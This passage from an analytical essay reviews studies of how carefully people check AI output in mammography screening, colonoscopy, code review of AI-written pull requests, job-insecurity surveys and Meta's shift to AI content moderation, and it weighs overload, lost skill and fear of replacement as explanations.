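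*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women who had ordinary screening. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and specificity was identical.

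The trial is strong evidence that one radiologist with good AI support can replace two without it, but weak evidence about motivation. Removing the second reader might have made radiologists more careful, and the AI's low risk scores might have made them less careful, but the trial measured only the combined effect.

### How detection can rise while care falls

A screening program can find more cancers even if its radiologists take less care. In an invented example, 100,000 women attend screening and 800 have cancer. The AI labels 60,000 scans normal, and 20 of those contain cancer. Among the other scans, the AI's safety net catches 80 of the cancers that radiologists miss.

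| | Found among normal-labeled scans | Found among other scans | Recovered by alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, careful radiologists | 15 | 585 | – | 600 |
| AI, equally careful radiologists | 15 | 585 | 80 | 680 |
| AI, careless only with normal-labeled scans | 5 | 585 | 80 | 670 |
| AI, careless with all scans | 5 | 546 | 80 | 631 |

A trial that compared the last row with the first would show 31 extra cancers and look like a success, but it would not show that careful radiologists with the same AI would have found another 49. PRAIM and MASAI compared screening with and without AI, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt AI. To find out whether radiologists had disengaged, researchers would have to compare programs that use the same AI, for example by hiding the "normal" label on a random sample of scans.

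The third row also shows that the program loses little if radiologists put in less effort only on scans that almost never contain cancer. It would lose more if they began to do the same on other scans.

### Long sessions and second readers in England

Radiologists who read hundreds of healthy scans in a row seem likely to show the vigilance decrement, and the CO-OPS trial tested this in English screening centers before AI arrived. The second reader went through some batches in the opposite order from the first. If attention fades during a batch, this should ensure that at least one reader is fresh for each scan. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports that the order made no difference to cancer detection among nearly 1.2 million women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with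 the same order.

The typical batch contained only 35 women, perhaps too few to tire the readers. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore used the trial's data to follow readers through as many as 200 scans without a break of 20 minutes or more. Average reading time dropped from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women recalled fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, but readers kept finding the same share of cancers.

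The researchers think that readers adopted a stricter criterion as they went on. Readers initially recalled so many doubtful cases that they missed almost no additional cancers when they stopped recalling the least suspicious ones. A Norwegian study that the researchers discuss found a similar fall in false alarms but also a small drop in cancers detected, about 5% over the first 100 scans, so the shift may not be harmless everywhere.

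Faster work can be equally good, which matters to anyone who monitors reviewers. The English readers also set their own pace and took breaks when they liked, which many moderators and labelers cannot do.

CO-OPS also provided a real-world version of the laboratory experiments on double checking, because in some centers the second reader could see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blinded and unblinded second readers. Among women attending their first screening, second readers agreed with a first reader's decision to recall 75% of the time when unblinded and 70% when blinded. When the first reader had passed one of these women as normal, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not.

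So a colleague's "normal" verdict did not discourage second readers from objecting. This need not contradict the eye-tracking experiment, in which readers missed far more cancers when the AI had marked nothing. Nearly all the women whom a first reader passes are healthy, so the 2.3% consists mostly of false alarms and could stay constant even if second readers missed a few more cancers. It is more reassuring that second readers detected cancer at almost the same rate (0.84% of all women when blinded, 0.83% when not). However, the centers were not assigned to blinding at random, and first readers in the blinded group also recalled fewer women, although blinding could not have affected them.

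### Lost skill in colonoscopy

A 2025 study from Poland shows how easily lost skill could be mistaken for lost motivation. Four centers introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 but still did some examinations without it, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

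Detection remained low in the examinations with the AI switched off, which suggests that the doctors had lost skill or had formed a habit of waiting for the software to point things out. Reduced effort would not fit the theory of perceived redundancy, which predicts that doctors who had been relying on the software would concentrate again when nobody and nothing else was looking for the adenoma.

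The evidence is inconclusive. HMP Global Learning Network quotes the researchers as describing "a negative effect on endoscopist behaviour", which could refer to either skill or effort. The patients seen before and after the change were different, though the decline persisted after adjustment for age and sex. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centers, but by very different amounts. Doctors found six cancers before the change and eight after, so the growths they missed after the change may have been mostly less serious ones.

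A simple way to test whether doctors detect less because they make less effort or because they have lost skill would be to tell them that a colleague will review the video of their next examination. Motivation can return quickly, so detection should recover at once if effort was the problem. If it recovers only after weeks of practice without AI, the doctors had lost skill.

### Liability and the fear of replacement

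Unlike most data labelers, radiologists have a legal reason to check carefully, because a patient may sue over a missed cancer. When errors are rare, this liability could replace the large bonus for each error caught ($625 in the earlier illustration). Suppose that one missed cancer in 100 leads to a lawsuit that costs the radiologist the equivalent of $100,000 in money, time and distress. Each miss then costs the radiologist $1,000 on average, which is more than the $625 bonus.

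The same threat could distort decisions. A false alarm seldom leads to a lawsuit, so a radiologist afraid of being sued might recall too many women, or accept every alert to avoid having to explain a rejection later. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts they saw (1,156 of 2,233), so any fear of being sued did not make them accept every alert.

The evidence on whether responsibility improves checking is indirect and mixed. Dratsch told RSNA that feeling accountable can help reduce automation bias, but the mammogram experiment did not test this. The radiologists recruited by Agarwal and colleagues knew they were assessing past patients whose care would not be affected. They were still about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed those patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. This suggests that professional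 habit can sustain effort without much legal or financial pressure. However, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists perform differently in experiments than in the clinic, and note that participants know no patient will suffer if they miss a cancer.

English readers also face milder accountability. They must audit their own performance against their peers', and each center reviews interval cancers every month. Readers can therefore expect to hear about a cancer they missed, much as the students in the simulated control room expected feedback. This may help explain why long sessions did not lead to more misses, but every center had audits, so CO-OPS cannot show what would happen without them.

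Radiologists have heard for a decade that AI will take their jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said, "We should stop training radiologists now." Screening programs have since run short of radiologists, so the threat probably feels less immediate to them than to content moderators. Yet PRAIM's results suggest that a program could leave more than half of its scans to the software.

PRAIM reports results on cancers, recalls and reading times, and Agarwal and colleagues report survey questions about the AI's accuracy and usefulness. Neither can show whether radiologists who expect to be replaced read less carefully. England's audits would make that question unusually easy to study. Researchers could ask readers how long they expect their jobs to last, then compare their answers with the cancers they later find and miss.

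## Studies of programmers reviewing AI-written code

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which shows the lines they want to add, remove or alter. Colleagues read it, comment on lines and ask for revisions. Once a reviewer approves it, someone merges it into the main code. Reviewers can approve without commenting, so the record shows who approved the change but not how carefully they read it.

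Many projects also have an AI reviewer that posts comments before a person reviews the code. The human reviewer then sees what the AI flagged and what it let pass, much like the second inspectors in Cymek's unblinded experiment. If an AI also wrote the code, reviewers may think their own review adds nothing because the AI writes good code and another AI has already examined it.

### A defect that passes the tests

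After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks. A coding agent wrote the code. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic tests before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

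The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it failed the tests, and a message explained the fault. In the last two it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden-defect tasks with usable results.

In one task, the agent had to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not expose this error, and neither would testing a canceled charge. A participant could expose it by testing a member who pays $50 and gets $50 back, whose total should be zero. The participant still had to notice that the program's answer was wrong, correct the code and test it again.

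The table shows how many participants got through each of these steps.

| Step | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a specific risk in the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 10 | 18 |

(The last row includes two people who fixed the defect without first testing a specific risk.)

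Only 6 of the 43 failures came from people who relied on the required tests alone. In 23, people made checks that were too general, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In 5 they investigated the wrong risk, in another 5 they got a result that revealed the defect but misread it, and in 4 they saw the defect but failed to fix it.

Few people failed because they skipped checking entirely. The 23 general checks are harder to interpret, since participants may have asked the agent to check its work as a token effort or because, as beginners, they had no better idea. Skill does seem to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

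The share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. People chose better checks and recognized nearly every defect that those checks exposed, though they didn't check more often. Between rounds, they had seen which of their first three solutions were wrong. That feedback may have helped, as the prospect of feedback did in the simulated control room. But they had also gained practice, and one participant said the results suggested that the tasks contained traps. A comparison group that received no results would have helped separate these explanations.

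### Confidence, time and eye movements

In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09, after they had seen their first results.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than people who gave themselves low ones. Participants rated themselves after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

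Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference in time spent looking was smaller than these figures suggest. Time spent was also a poor predictor of which tasks people got right. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a scheduling task in which 1 of 12 fixed the defect, but 6.1 minutes on the billing task, in which 9 of 12 did.

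When people fixed a defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, although some may have been waiting for the agent's correction. Either way, an employer who took constant typing as a sign of careful review would be misled.

Smart glasses tracked where participants looked. Across all the hidden-defect tasks, their eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it (147 compared with 167). But the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who both fixed and missed defects. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish success from failure.

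### A short-lived rise in care

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with failed tests, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between (p = 0.046). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may restore people's trust in the agent.

The 9% success rate after the correct task comes from only six people, and two more successes would have raised it to 27%. Participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure, so the failure itself raised success by at most 11 percentage points. Most of the contrast therefore comes from the very poor results after the correct task, and some tasks were much harder than others.

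### Approving by habit

Users of coding agents may also have to approve individual commands while the agent works. Some of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described approving commands without examining them. This is often called "approval fatigue", but the interviews cannot show that people became less careful as they approved more commands. One interviewee who knowingly skipped checks blamed a lack of discipline.

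The evidence on changes over time is better for pull requests. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used data from seven months of 2025 to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

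Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving code out of habit. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. This argument is unconvincing because comments are a poor measure of inspection. Better code gives reviewers less to comment on, and a reviewer who approves a change usually has fewer complaints than one who sends it back. The agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

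Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one reviewer. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A growing backlog is a more likely reason than ten extra hours of reading.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, 61% of whom said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request than a human-written one. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a person's.

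Both findings could be right, although people may describe stricter standards than they apply. In January 2025, the reviewers on GitHub approved AI-written changes less often than human-written ones, and this reversed only later. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 385 developers saw code labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on what they accepted, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect code.

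Reviewers may also hold back effort because they think the author has put in none. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues report that practitioners were more willing to review an AI-written change if a person had explained it, tested it and taken responsibility for it. A reviewer who refuses to do this work for the author may still think the change badly needs checking, and would look disengaged for a reason unrelated to feeling redundant.

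### Whether a person takes part at all

Two studies of public projects seem to contradict each other. One suggests that people seldom review AI-written code, and the other that they discuss it at greater length than human-written code.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI, and 16% had visible human participation in the review. The researchers counted silent approvals as no review, so the true share with human participation is higher.

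The low figure is probably due more to the projects than to AI authorship. In projects for which the researchers also had human-written pull requests, people took part in 30.1% of the AI-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The published counts imply a rate of about 10% in the remaining projects.

About 26% of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes. Counting every human comment as a review would therefore overstate how much people evaluated the AI's code.

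Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 conversations about particular pieces of code. Conversations that a person began were 11.8% longer on average if an AI had written the code. The two studies are compatible because this comparison leaves out every change on which no person commented, so people could take part in few reviews and still have longer conversations in those.

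A longer conversation isn't necessarily a more careful one, since the turn count includes the agent's replies. In one 16-turn example, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said that it could not create one, and much of the conversation was about that. Questions to understand the code made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on AI-written code, compared with 31% on human-written code. Perhaps reviewers were less curious about the AI's reasons, or saw little point in asking.

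### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests opened each month had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

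| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the changes and commented on a much smaller share. Yet the proportion of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. A manager might conclude that the lost human reviews had been unnecessary.

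Reverts are weak evidence for that conclusion because they count only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and programmers often repair a mistake with a new change instead of removing the old one. At this company, AI use was associated with a 2.6-fold increase in bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

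A revert rate also depends on both the quality of the review and the quality of the code. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, so 1% of changes still have an error when they are merged. If better AI cuts the initial error rate to 1.7% while reviewers' detection rate falls to 40%, about 1% of changes would still have an error when merged. The revert rate would stay the same, although reviewers would be missing 60% of the errors instead of 20%.

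### What developers say about their reviews

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Only 9% of the people they invited responded, and not everyone saw every question.

About 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Among those who were already working before AI-written code became common, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% less often. Most (56%) found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews. The same share found reviewing more mentally draining, while 24% disagreed. One interviewee, whose job was to stay in full control of the code, said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line."

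These answers mostly describe overload. Developers who want to be more thorough don't seem to think the check is pointless. The published questions cover workload, pressure and thoroughness, but not whether developers thought their reviews were unnecessary or expected AI to take over reviewing.

Some answers do suggest a different kind of motivation loss. Reviewing used to be a way to teach colleagues, but 62% agreed that it now felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. An interviewee whose comments went straight to the author's AI complained, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs." Under the collective effort model, such a reviewer may still catch errors but value the result less because no colleague learns from it.

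Another developer was reluctant to automate reviews because they were "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product." Learning about the product gives a reviewer a reason to read even code that is almost certainly correct, a reason that a data labeler or a moderator may not have. The simple calculation of when a check is worth doing leaves out this benefit.

Of the developers who answered, 78% said AI had raised the quality of their own reviewing and 4% said it had lowered it. But 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Given how confident people were about the hidden defects they missed, we can't infer much from either answer about how many errors got through.

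Developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty handling the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest developers were most eager to try it.

### When an AI reviewer has already commented

If an AI's review makes people feel unneeded, they would be expected to check less carefully when they can see its comments, even if their workload has not grown. None of these studies tested this directly. The company's records come closest, since human review declined while AI review spread. But the workload per reviewer doubled over the same period, and the company later began to approve some changes automatically, so its policy had removed the human reviewer in those cases.

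The figures fit overload better than reduced effort. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. This pattern would be expected if reviewers had time for a fixed number of careful reviews and approved the rest with little scrutiny. If the AI's comments had made them ease off, the number of careful reviews per person should have fallen. The evidence isn't conclusive, because without the AI reviewer, the heavier workload might have led people to comment on more changes.

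He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. So reviewers don't seem to have paid less attention to AI-written code, although the comparison doesn't measure the effect of AI review.

The counts from Duma and colleagues also show little sign that an AI's comments drive people away. People took part in 29% of the human-written changes with AI comments and 32% of those without. For AI-written changes, the figures were 37% and 17%. However, the counts do not show whether the AI or the person came first. Some of the AI comments were probably replies to a person, and a large or risky change may attract both kinds of reviewer.

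People also have reasons not to leave code review to AI. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by people. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of developers said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. A reviewer who has seen an AI miss things has less reason to feel redundant. Similarly, second inspectors in earlier experiments eased off only when the first checker seemed reliable.

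A company could separate the AI's influence from overload by hiding the AI reviewer's comments on a random half of pull requests until the human review was finished. Each reviewer would have the same queue and hours for both halves, so overload could not be the reason if people caught fewer seeded errors when the comments were visible. They might still be assuming that lines the AI hadn't commented on were correct, rather than feeling unneeded, so the company would also have to ask them what they thought their own review added.

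## Surveys of workers who fear replacement by AI

Researchers who study job insecurity ask people directly whether they fear losing their jobs, which those who surveyed programmers did not do. They usually find that fearful workers are less engaged and perform slightly worse, but it is much harder to show that fear is the cause.

### One question about anxiety

The most ambitious attempt to show cause and effect is a study from Keio University in Tokyo, *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026). It used answers from 9,117 people in Japan who had a job and had tried AI, taken from an online survey that ran from December 2025 to February 2026.

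Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I am anxious that my job might be replaced by AI" from 1 to 7. Nearly half (47%) strongly disagreed, and only 17% agreed at least somewhat.

Three statements about energy, pride and fit with the job measured engagement on a scale from 3 to 12. One statement covered whether the work felt meaningful, and another whether the person wanted to quit. Five more measured "quiet quitting", which includes doing the bare minimum and taking as many breaks as possible. Of these measures, quiet quitting is the closest to a reviewer's effort, though none of its five statements concerns accuracy.

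### Using the job to predict the fear

Directly comparing anxious and calm workers could mislead, because a gloomy person may both fear AI and dislike the job, and a bad employer can cause both feelings. Yamada and colleagues therefore wanted an *instrumental variable*, something that makes people more anxious about AI but has no other connection to how they feel about their work. The ideal would be a lottery that made randomly chosen workers more anxious about AI.

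The UN's International Labour Organization has an index that scores how much of an occupation's work generative AI could technically do. The researchers used it to give each person a score between 0 and 1, based on their industry and type of job. People with higher scores were more anxious.

For example, clerical workers in hospitals and clinics score 0.58 on the index, while professional staff there, such as nurses, score 0.29. According to the simpler of the study's two models, this difference makes the clerks 0.23 points more anxious and 0.48 points less engaged. If anxiety about AI is the only reason for the gap in engagement, each point of anxiety must lower engagement by about 2.1 points (0.48 divided by 0.23).

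That assumption is very hard to accept, because Yamada and colleagues adjusted for education, income, type of contract and several other things, but not for occupation. They say they could not do so with their data. Nurses may take more pride in their work than billing clerks do, and probably did so before generative AI existed.

### Results that are too large

The table compares the researchers' preferred model with the simpler one.

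| Outcome | Effect of anxiety in the preferred model | Change per point of anxiety in the simpler model | Width of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Lower | −2.12 | 9 points |
| Sense of meaning | Lower | −1.02 | 3 points |
| Wish to quit | Higher | +0.01 (no detectable change) | 3 points |
| Quiet quitting | No detectable change | +0.72 | 20 points |

"Strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" are six steps apart, so the simpler model implies that the most anxious workers lose 12.7 points of engagement on a scale only nine points wide. This impossible result suggests that the index also reflects other differences between jobs, and that the method attributes all of their effects to anxiety.

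The preferred model suits the answers better because it treats them as ordered ratings. It assumes that the unmeasured influences on anxiety and engagement follow bell curves. This assumption alone can produce an estimate, even if the instrument has no influence on anxiety. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that the index protects against it.

Their results for smaller groups make this doubtful. Among the 587 self-employed people, the index had no detectable relation to anxiety in the analysis of engagement. The model still produced a large and highly significant effect, and this time anxiety *raised* engagement. The researchers suggest that people would be unlikely to neglect their own business under threat. That is plausible, but this estimate is poor evidence for it because the index did not work as an instrument for anxiety in this group.

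Yamada and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a Japanese index of automation risk that covers robots as well as AI. The two indexes differ on which jobs are at risk. In manufacturing, cleaners and packers score lowest of any job type on the first index and highest on the second. Yet the preferred model's estimate for the most anxious workers barely changed, from −2.35 to −2.33 standard deviations of engagement. The researchers take this as a sign that the finding is robust, but it could equally mean that neither index affects the estimate much.

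The results are also probably less certain than they look. Everyone with the same industry and job type has the same score, so the 9,117 people share at most 180 scores. The researchers allowed for similarities among people in the same prefecture, but not among people in the same kind of job.

The study shows that people in jobs more exposed to AI tend to be more anxious about it. Fear may well reduce engagement, but these estimates can't establish whether it does or by how much. The evidence for an effect on the wish to quit is even weaker, because the effect disappears in the simpler model and reverses among people aged 36 to 55 in the preferred one. The researchers attribute the lack of an effect on quiet quitting to Japanese workers' fear of looking expendable, but there is an effect in the simpler model.

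### What a small correlation means

Surveys of job insecurity in general are far more numerous. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* combines 106 studies of 50,928 people in 33 countries. Insecurity had a correlation of −0.14 with how well people did their main tasks and −0.16 with safety performance, such as following safety rules. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 a perfect negative one.)

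*Opportunity or threat* (Song, Zeng and Su, 2026) combined studies of workers who see AI as a threat to their careers. Across 15 samples with 4,209 people, workers who felt more threatened tended to perform worse at their jobs (correlation −0.23, plausible range −0.32 to −0.15).

One way to interpret these numbers is to imagine workers split into a more insecure half and a more secure half. If insecurity had no relation to performance, 50% of each group would perform better than the median worker.

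| Kind of performance | Correlation with insecurity | Share of the more insecure half who do better than the median |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | −0.14 | 46% |
| Main tasks, as rated by supervisors | −0.09 | 47% |
| Safety | −0.16 | 45% |
| Job performance, where AI is the threat | −0.23 | 43% |

(The shares assume that both measures follow bell curves.)

An employer who tried to identify careless workers by asking who felt insecure would therefore be wrong almost as often as right. A weak correlation can still matter across a large workforce, but the damage would be modest. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If insecurity were related to detection as it is to safety, a reviewer one standard deviation more insecure than average would catch 78.4%, missing 108 of 500 errors instead of 100.

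The correlations behind these averages also differ widely between regions. The correlation with task performance was −0.04 in Scandinavia, where people who lose their jobs get generous support, and −0.20 in southern Europe. This fits the idea that fear does less harm where losing a job has milder consequences. But the pattern for safety was the opposite, with −0.20 in Scandinavia and −0.05 in southern Europe.

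### When insecure people work harder

A later meta-analysis by Jiang, Lawrence and Xu, summarized in the University of Auckland's *Addressing Work Stressors*, looked for changes of direction that a linear correlation could miss. As job insecurity rose, task performance fell but began to rise again beyond a certain point, while safety behavior kept falling.

In *Is job insecurity really the great motivator some managers believe it is*, Jiang (2022) explains that very insecure people do more of what managers can see and reward, including voluntary overtime, but calls this motivating effect "very weak". Similarly, threatened workers in Probst's layoff experiments produced more but broke more safety rules. Careful review is more like following a safety rule than producing visible output, because nobody notices a skipped check until something goes wrong. The steady fall in safety behavior is therefore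 probably the better guide to how frightened reviewers would act.

Fear of AI may also push people to learn about it. In *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people in Japan and the United States information about how many jobs generative AI might replace. In Japan, expecting more replacement made people more willing to use AI at work. Because the researchers changed people's expectations, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

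However, the information changed those expectations only slightly. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that in an experiment in the same two countries, Japanese respondents whose first guess was one percentage point below the experts' forecast raised their guess by about 0.03 points.

A reviewer's willingness to use AI is an ambiguous sign. Labelers who study the system to learn where it fails would say they are willing to use AI, but so would labelers who have a chatbot do their checking. An employer would want to encourage the first group and stop the second.

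*The AI workplace paradox* (2026) describes a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which workers in exposed jobs recognized the threat but readily adopted the tools. In the studies that Song and colleagues combined, people who worked more closely with AI were more likely to see it as a threat (a correlation of 0.22), but they also performed better (0.31).

These results may be mixed partly because expecting to lose a job is different from worrying about it. A radiologist close to retirement, for example, could be certain that AI will take over and not mind. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 535 samples, Jiang and Lavaysse found that worry was more strongly related to most outcomes than people's estimates of the risk were. The Keio survey asked about anxiety, whereas Aoki and colleagues changed expectations.

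### Fear and effort from the same questionnaire

In most of these surveys, the same people report both their fear and their performance. Someone in a bad mood may answer every question gloomily, which creates a correlation even if the work is fine. Supervisors' ratings avoid this problem. For task performance, they correlated less strongly with job insecurity than workers' own ratings did (−0.09 compared with −0.15). But for voluntary contributions, such as helping colleagues, the correlations were nearly the same (−0.15 for supervisors' ratings and −0.14 for workers' own), so mood can't explain the whole correlation.

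Supervisors can see that a moderator is slow or often absent, but they may never learn that the moderator approved a harmful post. Reviewers may also be unaware of their mistakes, since the programmers who missed hidden defects were mostly confident in their solutions.

Poor performers also have more reason to be afraid, which could explain part of the link between fear and performance. In the figures from Song and colleagues, workers who were more skilled and experienced with AI saw it as less of a threat (a correlation of −0.20) and performed better (0.49). Multiplying these two correlations gives about −0.10, so differences in skill alone could produce over two-fifths of the −0.23 correlation between seeing AI as a threat and performance. This estimate is rough because the three figures come from different sets of studies.

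Working conditions can also cause both fear and poor performance. Keim, Landis and colleagues (2014), in *Why do employees worry about their jobs*, found that employees felt less secure in their jobs where their duties were unclear and the organization communicated little. Vague instructions will also lead a labeler to make more mistakes, whether or not AI is a threat.

Following people over time should help to establish whether insecurity or poor performance comes first. In studies that measured insecurity first and task performance later, the correlation was too close to zero to establish a link. This counts against lasting harm, although fear may affect people's work for a few weeks and then fade before the second questionnaire.

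### Missed errors and reviewers

None of these surveys counted the errors that people missed. The nearest evidence concerns accidents at work. *Job insecurity and accident under reporting* summarizes a study of 786 employees in the United States and 563 in Italy, all in safety-critical industries. Workers who felt insecure in their jobs were more likely to have had an accident and less likely to have told the company about it.

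People know when they have had an accident, so those who kept quiet must have had a reason other than failing to notice. Frightened reviewers might also keep quiet about errors they notice if they thought that objecting would mark them as troublemakers. Their criterion for objecting would become stricter, but their sensitivity to errors would not change.

These surveys also provide little evidence about reviewers in particular. *The Impact of HR Recruiters' Artificial Intelligence Awareness on Job Performance* (Issa and Türköz, 2025) covers perhaps the occupation most similar to reviewing, but recruiters mainly judge applicants rather than an AI's work. The meta-analyses combine many occupations and give no separate results for people who check AI output. The Keio survey sorted everyone into nine broad types of job, so a content moderator could have been in the same category as a payroll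 clerk.

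## Reports from content moderation and data labeling

Surveys rarely single out people who check AI output, but journalists spoke to many of them in 2026. Meta and TikTok were replacing moderators with AI, and some of the people paid to rate AI answers admitted to cheating or giving up. Such accounts can show that a belief or behavior exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist.

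### The cuts at Meta

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside contractors for moderation once its newer AI systems consistently outperformed its existing methods. AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing tactics. People would still make decisions such as those on appeals over disabled accounts.

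By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Contractors were the first to lose their jobs. The models had learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

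In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a "mess", according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said that the remaining staff work in "skeleton teams", and one person trying to raise a problem found that whole teams no longer existed. Employees also said that the AI misunderstands nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts it should leave up.

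Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. These figures are relative, so if moderators found 500 violations in a batch of posts and made 100 mistakes, the AI would find 550 violations and make 87 mistakes. The AI would do better, but moderators checking it would still have 87 mistakes to find, so they would be wrong to conclude that their checks add nothing.

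The comparison also depends on how hard the moderators were trying. The Decoder dates the tests to March or later, by which time Meta had announced that it would use fewer contractors. Suppose that moderators normally catch 80% of violations, but worry about their jobs has lowered this to 73%. An AI that catches 80% would then find about 10% more than they do, even though it only matches their normal rate. There is no evidence that this happened. Meta says that before deploying a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, who may also be the least worried about losing their jobs. But a test against people who know they are being phased out can't show how well they would do if their jobs were secure.

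### What the published error rates leave out

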